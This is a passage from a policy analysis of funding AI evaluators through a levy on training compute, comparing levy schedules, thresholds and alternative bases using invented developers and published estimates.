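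Some harms do not require a frontier model. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year, though size is not the same as training compute. Puri also simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough for any of them. The simulations measured computing needs and assumed that small models are good enough for these campaigns, which Puri concedes is not fully proved.

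Frontier evaluators mostly look for large-scale dangers, so a levy on a few big developers needn't cover smaller ones. But because it would leave those out, legislators couldn't honestly present a charge per FLOP as making every developer pay for the risks its models create.

### Compute as a sign of means

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that obligations be proportionate to the risk and within the resources of the organisations that must meet them. Large training runs are expensive, so compute should indicate something about a developer's resources. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, assuming a chip rent of $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. The earlier example came to $139 million. A developer that can afford a run at either $70 million or $139 million can afford a levy of $500,000.

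Training compute becomes a weaker signal of ability to pay as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years for the chips used in machine learning. If that continued, the $139 million run would cost about $70 million in two years and $35 million in four, while the levy on it stayed at $500,000. The levy would gradually apply to poorer developers.

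The share of research and development (R&D) compute spending that goes on final training runs also varies between companies, as estimates by Epoch AI show:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

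Z.ai spent about 50% more than MiniMax on R&D compute but less on final runs, so a levy on final runs would probably charge Z.ai less. The shares of spending that went to final runs have wide margins of error, and dollars only roughly track computing operations. But comparing OpenAI with MiniMax points in the same direction, since MiniMax would pay more than twice as much as OpenAI for each dollar of R&D compute.

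### Three developers

Three invented developers show where compute works as a measure of means and where it doesn't.

| Developer | Yearly income | Training compute | Levy | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $3 billion from investors | $10 million in sales | 3 × 10^26 | $1.5 million | 15% |
| Profitable company with efficient training | $20 billion in sales | 9 × 10^25 | $450,000, or nothing if the threshold is 10^26 | 0.002%, or nothing |
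| Non-profit with donated chips | $30 million in grants | 1.2 × 10^26 | $600,000 | 2% |

For the start-up, compute is a much better guide to ability to pay than revenue. A company that has just spent about $417 million on one run can pay another $1.5 million, whatever its revenue. But it may have spent the money by the time the levy is due, and if a cloud company supplied the chips in exchange for shares, it may never have had much cash. A developer that knows the rate in advance can still budget for the levy along with the run's other costs.

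A levy based on training compute would badly undercharge a profitable company whose models use little of it, and real companies have moved in this direction. Anthropic would owe nothing for most of its 2026 Claude models under the American threshold, yet Epoch AI puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, but the levy on its flagship model would have fallen from $1.9 million for GPT-4.5 to $330,000 for GPT-5.

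A charge based on ability to pay is supposed to depend on how much money a developer has, and these efficient developers have plenty. Rewarding efficient training might be a reason to tax compute for its own sake, but it isn't a reason to base an ability-to-pay charge on compute.

A charge based on training compute counts the non-profit's donated chips as wealth. Its $600,000 bill would pay for nearly two technical staff at IFP's salary figure. Few non-profits train at this scale, and some need much less compute than their rivals. According to Epoch AI, AllenAI's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens.

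Publishing a model's weights is a poor reason for an exemption, because developers that do so differ in their ability to pay. Other companies can run an open model without paying its developer, so a small laboratory may earn almost nothing from it. But Meta and Alibaba have also released open models, and both can afford a levy. A revenue threshold would exempt the non-profit but not Meta or Alibaba. It would also exempt the start-up, unless the law added a spending test like the one in the FRONTIER Act. Neither test would raise the efficient company's bill, which would require a different levy base.

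### Taxes meant to change what developers do

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons to tax AI. A tax can discourage harm to others by making those who cause it pay, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. It can also redistribute AI's costs and gains, or fund regulatory capacity, which is the purpose of an evaluation levy. Faivre and Cen see a practical advantage to taxes in the United States, where Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority when other legislation would stall. They also warn that a badly aimed tax can fall on the wrong companies or drive the taxed activity abroad.

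Christoph makes the proposal closest to a compute levy in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and issue permits that developers could trade. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier on the permits each developer needs. If the multiplier were 0.8 for strong safeguards and 1.5 for weak ones, for example, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need permits for 8 × 10^25 or 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a flat levy both developers would pay $500,000, so the levy lacks the multiplier's incentive to improve safeguards. Revenue from permit auctions could fund auditing and evaluation in countries that have little of either.

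Christoph admits that "compute is not harm" and expects developers to try splitting up runs to stay below the compute threshold. If the scheme financed an evaluation fund, the evaluator's verdict would change the developer's bill, giving the developer another reason to pressure the evaluator. The fund's income would also depend on the price of permits, and Europe's carbon price crashed in the market's early years after governments issued too many permits.

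*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing the use of models instead. A 10% token tax would add ten cents to each dollar a final customer pays for tokens, and companies below a set revenue would be exempt. Irwin and colleagues rate a FLOP tax, which charges for computing operations, as easy to audit but risky for innovation. Their main objection is that it measures the wrong thing. If a developer finds a way to write the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, its FLOP tax halves even though customers get the same output. A training levy would also halve if a developer learned to train an equally capable model with half the compute. Irwin and colleagues nevertheless welcome combining a token tax with a FLOP tax.

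Other incentives don't involve compute. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel propose tax credits for safety research and penalties for breaking the rules. The penalties would fund public research on safety.

Critics of compute taxes object that computing is an input to other production. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* cites a textbook result by the economists Diamond and Mirrlees, which holds that a government that needs revenue should tax final consumption rather than intermediate goods. A tax on an input raises the cost of everything made with it and pushes firms into less efficient ways of producing. A tax on computing would, for example, make drug discovery and weather forecasting more expensive.

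Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that governments tax cigarettes to discourage smoking, and that it would be a mistake to want people to compute less. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) traces the idea of taxing compute to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal to tax robots. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* favours taxes on consumption for now, but says governments may eventually have to tax AI systems themselves if those systems come to produce most economic value and absorb much of the world's resources.

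### Why an evaluation levy would change little

These arguments concern much larger taxes than an evaluation levy, which at the example rate adds 0.36% to the cost of compute. If developers cut their training by 1% for every 1% rise in its price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would shrink to about 9.96 × 10^25. Better methods would make up the difference in about 14 hours at Ho's central estimate of a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, or in two days at the low end of the range.

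The economic loss is even smaller in proportion, because it grows with the square of the tax rate. A standard approximation is

loss ≈ ½ × responsiveness × (tax rate)² × spending,

where responsiveness is the percentage fall in training for each 1% rise in price. With a responsiveness of 1, the levy on this run would cause a loss of

½ × 1 × 0.0036² × $139 million ≈ $900

in order to raise $500,000. A tax of 20%, which might really slow training down, would cause a loss of about $2.8 million on the same run, some 3,000 times as much. The formula leaves out the benefits that AI brings to people other than the developer, which the critics stress, but the levy would put at risk only the benefits of the 0.4% of training that it deterred.

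The critics' objection is therefore weak against a levy of this size. For the same reason, supporters can't claim that the levy would make developers more cautious. Legislators who want to slow training or reward better safeguards would need a much higher charge or a different policy, and would then have to answer the critics' objection in full.

### The move towards reinforcement learning and inference

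Developers have shifted spending from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference, which weakens all three grounds. Transformer, a news outlet, calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI instead focused on post-training, where extra compute gave better returns. Reinforcement learning counts as training compute, but *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold ignores inference. That paper suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. The levy on a model with that capability would then fall from $500,000 to $5,000 with no fall in risk. A company that moved half its training budget to inference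 would also appear half as able to pay, though its total spending hadn't changed. A tax high enough to discourage training would push developers further towards inference, which the tax wouldn't cover.

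## How a levy schedule would divide the bill

The schedule can matter as much as the compute figures. In the example below, the same developer owes between $20 million and $40 million depending on the schedule. Charging in proportion to compute makes the fund depend on one company, while flatter schedules take a larger share of small developers' training budgets.

### Four developers share $50 million

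This example uses four hypothetical developers. In one year, W trains with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, X with 10^27, Y with 2 × 10^26 and Z with 2 × 10^25. Each figure is the developer's total for the year and counts every operation once, so splitting a training run in two does not change it. The fund needs $50 million, which is between the $10 million a year that CAISI receives and the $84 million that IFP thinks it could need.

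Under every schedule here, the authority gives each developer some points and divides the budget in proportion to them:

bill = $50 million × (developer's points ÷ everyone's points)

The schedules differ only in how they convert compute into points. The four compute totals are 500, 100, 20 and 2, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

- **Proportional.** Points equal compute, so there are 622 in all. W pays 500/622 of $50 million, or $40.2 million. The rate works out at about $0.8 million per 10^26 FLOP.
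- **Square root.** The points are √500 ≈ 22.4, √100 = 10, √20 ≈ 4.5 and √2 ≈ 1.4, for a total of 38.2. This curve follows the cost of running a model during tests better than a flat rate does.
- **Tenfold steps.** Points are the number of tenfold steps from 10^25 FLOP up to the developer's total, which is the base-10 logarithm of the figures above. X is exactly two steps up. W is 2.70 steps up, Y 1.30 and Z 0.30, for a total of 6.30.
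- **Bands.** A developer gets 1 point if its total is between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, 4 points between 10^26 and 10^27, and 10 points from 10^27 upwards. That makes 25 points at $2 million each.

| Developer | Proportional | Square root | Tenfold steps | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | $40.2 million (80%) | $29.2 million (58%) | $21.4 million (43%) | $20 million (40%) |
| X | $8.0 million (16%) | $13.1 million (26%) | $15.9 million (32%) | $20 million (40%) |
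| Y | $1.6 million (3%) | $5.8 million (12%) | $10.3 million (21%) | $8 million (16%) |
| Z | $0.16 million (0.3%) | $1.8 million (4%) | $2.4 million (5%) | $2 million (4%) |

Bands are the easiest to administer, because the authority only has to place each developer in the right one. But X is exactly on the edge of a band. If it cut its training compute by 1%, from 10^27 to 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP, it would drop from 10 points to 4 and its bill would fall from $20 million to $10.5 million. The other three developers would have to pay the $9.5 million difference.

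Income tax avoids this problem by applying each rate only to the income within its band. A levy could do the same by charging the full rate on the first 10^26 FLOP, a quarter of that rate from there to 10^27, and a tenth of it beyond that. W would have 10 + 90/4 + 400/10 = 72.5 points, X 32.5, Y 12.5 and Z 2. The bills would be $30.3 million, $13.6 million, $5.2 million and $0.8 million, close to the square-root result, and X would save only about $76,000 by cutting its compute by 1%.

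Schedules that flatten towards the top also reward mergers. Under the tenfold-step rule, X and Y together owe $26.2 million, but a merged company with 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP would owe $20.5 million. The proportional rule would charge them the same total whether or not they merged.

### Dependence on the largest payer

If W left the market or won an exemption and the fund still needed $50 million, the other three developers would each owe 5.1 times as much under the proportional rule. X's bill would rise from $8 million to $41 million. The three would owe 2.4 times as much under the square-root rule, and about 1.7 times as much under either tenfold steps or bands.

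W could also withhold its payment while it fought the levy in court. The fund would need a reserve of $40 million under the proportional rule, or $21 million under tenfold steps, to cover a year without that payment. Even if W always paid on time, an evaluator that gets four-fifths of its income from one company would have trouble meeting Anthropic's standard that evaluators must not depend financially on the company they test. W couldn't choose its evaluator or cut the evaluator's pay, but it could lobby to repeal the levy.

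Capping any one company's share would reduce dependence on W, but with a fixed budget and only four payers, the other three would have to pay more. With a cap of 40%, W pays $20 million and the others split the remaining $30 million in proportion to compute. X's part of that is $24.6 million, which exceeds the cap. If the authority caps X as well, Y and Z must pay the remaining $10 million, and Y's bill rises from $1.6 million to $9.1 million.

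### What a misstatement is worth

If W understated its compute by 30%, it would declare 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP. An understatement of that size is somewhat more than the European Commission's error margin would allow. The table shows what W would save, and what Z would save by doing the same, if all other developers declared accurately.

| Schedule | W saves | Z saves |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $3.1 million | $48,000 |
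| Square root | $2.2 million | $290,000 |
| Tenfold steps | $0.7 million | $1.2 million |
| Bands | Nothing | Nothing |

When W understates its training compute, the other developers make up the difference. Under the proportional rule, each of their bills rises by 32%, which costs X an extra $2.6 million. Under tenfold steps, their bills rise by 2.5%.

The tenfold-step rule therefore works well for errors by large developers but badly for errors near the threshold. Understating compute by 30% removes 0.155 of a step whatever the developer's size. That is 6% of W's 2.70 steps but more than half of Z's 0.30. Z would save more money than W despite being a small fraction of its size, so an authority using this rule would have to audit its smallest payers most closely.

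Larger errors are likely if a developer refuses to declare its training compute and the authority has to rely on outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Large Scale AI Models* treats even its highest-confidence entries as accurate only within a factor of three. An estimate three times too low would cut W's bill by $11.3 million under the proportional rule and $2.3 million under tenfold steps. The authority could discourage refusals by billing at the top of the estimated range.

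### The charge as a share of training cost

At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million, so the proportional charge of $0.8 million adds roughly 0.6%. The $2 rent is an assumption, but on the same chips the charge would stay below 1% of the run's cost at any rent above about $1.16. Heim and Koessler's lower estimate of $70 million for such a run would put the charge at about 1.1%.

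Only the proportional rule takes the same share from everybody:

| Developer | Cost of compute | Proportional | Square root | Tenfold steps | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | $6.9 billion | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| X | $1.4 billion | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Y | $278 million | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Z | $28 million | 0.6% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 7.2% |

Under tenfold steps, Z pays 28 times as large a share of its compute cost as W, which is enough to affect what Z does. A developer that stops at 10^25 FLOP owes nothing. Doubling its training compute to Z's level would cost another $13.9 million in compute and $2.4 million in levy, a surcharge of 17%. An evaluation levy is too small to discourage training under the proportional rule, and too small to discourage large developers under any of these rules, but it could discourage a small developer under the flatter ones.

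### Growth in training runs

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest run it knew of in mid-2026 was Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from there would put the largest run at about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, the figure used for W. Either growth in the largest runs has slowed or developers no longer disclose enough for outsiders to see it. The first explanation seems to fit at least Anthropic, which has said that some of its models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP.

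The number of large models is easier to establish. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which is a minimum because developers don't disclose every model. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating from current trends, Epoch AI projects about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027.

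When training compute grows this fast, it matters whether the law fixes the rate or the budget. Suppose all four developers increase theirs fivefold each year. The rates below are per 10^26 FLOP.

| Year | Combined compute | Income if the rate stays at $804,000 | Rate if the budget stays at $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP | $50 million | $804,000 |
| 2 | 3.1 × 10^28 FLOP | $250 million | $161,000 |
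| 3 | 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP | $1.25 billion | $32,000 |
| 4 | 7.8 × 10^29 FLOP | $6.25 billion | $6,400 |

Evaluators couldn't sensibly spend $6.25 billion in the fourth year, and by then the levy would be a general tax on AI training, open to the objections that economists make to taxes on compute. A fixed rate can also raise too little. If W trained with only 10^27 FLOP one year while the others used as much compute as before, income would fall from $50 million to $17.8 million.

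A fixed budget avoids this problem for the fund but shifts it to the other payers. In W's quiet year, X's bill would rise from $8 million to $22.5 million even though X had trained no more than before. Basing the charge on a three-year average of compute would make the jump smaller. The legislature could also let the budget rise each year with evaluators' costs, as long as someone has to justify the increase.

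If every developer's training compute grew fivefold in a year, the proportional and square-root rules would divide a fixed budget exactly as before. The tenfold-step rule would divide it differently, because its charges depend on how far each developer is above a fixed line. Z would be a full step above 10^25 FLOP and its bill would rise from $2.4 million to $5.5 million, while W's would fall from $21.4 million to $18.7 million. The authority could prevent this by raising the line as fast as training compute grows.

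### Sacks's objection to a line at 10^25

The compute threshold is already disputed in Washington. In October 2026, a draft federal safety bill written by Anthropic began to circulate in Congress. It treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, responded with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

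Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, arguing that the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that established companies could absorb the resulting costs more easily than smaller firms and independent developers, which would give them a competitive advantage.

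The proposal behind the bill, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), uses a financial test as well as a compute threshold. It would cover only developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* estimates that only a handful of companies meet both tests: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta.

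Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft bill translated the framework's ideas into legislative language, and he accepted that it could be improved (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered the general charge of favouring incumbents. He said the company tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, often through exemptions based on revenue or spending (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

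Sacks is right about a threshold based on compute alone, because many start-ups could cross it. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise, and the price falls as chips improve. If the bill keeps the framework's financial test, though, most of those start-ups would be exempt. His word "eventually" is still partly justified, because more companies will pass $1 billion in research spending as the industry grows, and the exemption will protect them only if the annual review raises that limit quickly enough.

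Raising the compute threshold to 10^27 FLOP could exempt some of the most capable models, such as the Anthropic models that used less than 10^26 FLOP, and would benefit the companies that train most efficiently. A low threshold combined with a financial test covers those models without charging small companies.

*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* accepts that the test spares small laboratories but warns that the threshold marks out a "permissioned frontier", where the safety apparatus an established company already has becomes a legal condition for deployment. A levy is a much lighter burden than the outside evaluation and recurring reports the framework demands, but it can create a similar jump in obligations at the threshold. If X had $490 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending, it would owe nothing. At $510 million in AI revenue, it would owe $8 million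 under the proportional rule or $15.9 million, 3% of that revenue, under tenfold steps.

How much a levy favours incumbents depends heavily on the schedule. Suppose a line at 10^25 FLOP, with no financial test, brought in ten start-ups the size of Z:

| | Each new start-up pays | W's bill falls |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $156,000 | From $40.2 million to $38.9 million |
| Tenfold steps | $1.6 million | From $21.4 million to $14.5 million |

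Under tenfold steps, W would save almost $7 million a year if the law covered more of its small competitors. A proportional levy would give W much less reason to want them covered.

An allowance would meet Sacks's objection more directly. If the authority charged in proportion to compute but ignored each developer's first 10^26 FLOP, Z and the ten start-ups would pay nothing. Y would pay $0.8 million, X $7.6 million and W $41.5 million. Bills would not jump at the 10^26 threshold, because a developer just above it would owe almost nothing. However, the authority would depend even more on W, which would provide 83% of the money.

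### Using compute only to decide who pays

A mixed design uses compute to decide which developers pay and another measure to divide the bill among them. In comments on California's draft policy report, LawAI also saw compute as a first filter, to be paired with tiers, carve-outs and exemptions. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If Epoch's extrapolation is right, even a threshold of 10^26 FLOP will be too low to do this by early 2027, so a levy aimed at those models would need either a threshold that rises over time or a second test.

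The next table gives invented figures for the four developers' revenue, spending and number of models. Its bottom four rows show how each measure would divide the $50 million.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $10 billion | $30 billion | $9.8 billion | $0.2 billion |
| AI research and development | $25 billion | $18 billion | $6.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Models evaluated | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
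| **Bill by revenue** | $10 million | $30 million | $9.8 million | $0.2 million |
| **Bill by research spending** | $25 million | $18 million | $6.5 million | $0.5 million |
| **Bill by number of models** | $10 million | $25 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| **Part by model, part by research spending** | $19 million | $20.8 million | $7.9 million | $2.3 million |

All four versions reduce the fund's dependence on W, though the revenue version makes it depend on X instead, which pays 60%. Under any of them, W could understate its compute by as much as 90% and still owe the same amount, because it would remain far above the threshold. The authority would need a precise compute figure only from developers close to it.

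A levy based on revenue would miss well-funded start-ups with few sales, and it would need a definition of revenue. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue derived from AI, so a company that builds a model into its search engine or office software would have to decide how much of those sales to attribute to the model. The thresholds are also far from settled. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, an earlier Anthropic proposal, gave an example revenue threshold of about $100 million a year, a fifth of the figure in the framework.

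A levy on research spending would also cover those start-ups, but companies could understate their spending. If W reported 30% less than it spent, it would save $4.4 million, more than it could save by understating its compute by 30% under the proportional rule. But financial auditors already check a company's total spending, unlike its compute, so any dispute would be over which projects count as AI. Spending on safety research would raise the bill unless the law excluded it, and an exclusion would bring back the disputes over what counts as safety work.

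The Carnegie Endowment (2025) goes further and suggests that regulation be triggered by characteristics of companies instead of models, such as a company's total yearly spending on AI research and development or on compute. A levy could similarly be based on a company's total compute, which would remove the need to separate training from experiments or abandoned runs. But it would then also charge for the compute used to serve customers, which has little to do with evaluators' work, and excluding that compute would require the logs and audits that the broader measure was supposed to avoid. Epoch AI already estimates total compute for five leading developers, so outsiders could at least spot a wildly false figure.

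Charging by the number of models matches the evaluators' workload most closely, but it costs Z $5 million, or 1% of its research spending, compared with 0.04% for W. It also gives developers a reason to release fewer, larger updates or to describe a new model as a version of an old one.

The last row of the table splits the budget by what it pays for. Evaluating each of the ten models costs $2 million, which its developer pays directly. The other $30 million pays for building tests, monitoring the field and keeping spare staff, all of which benefit every evaluation. The developers share that amount in proportion to research spending. No company pays more than 42% of the total. Z's $2.3 million is still heavy for its size, but the framework's financial test would exempt it. If the fund evaluated Z's model anyway, spreading that $2.3 million over the other three developers in proportion to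 their bills would raise each bill by about 5%.
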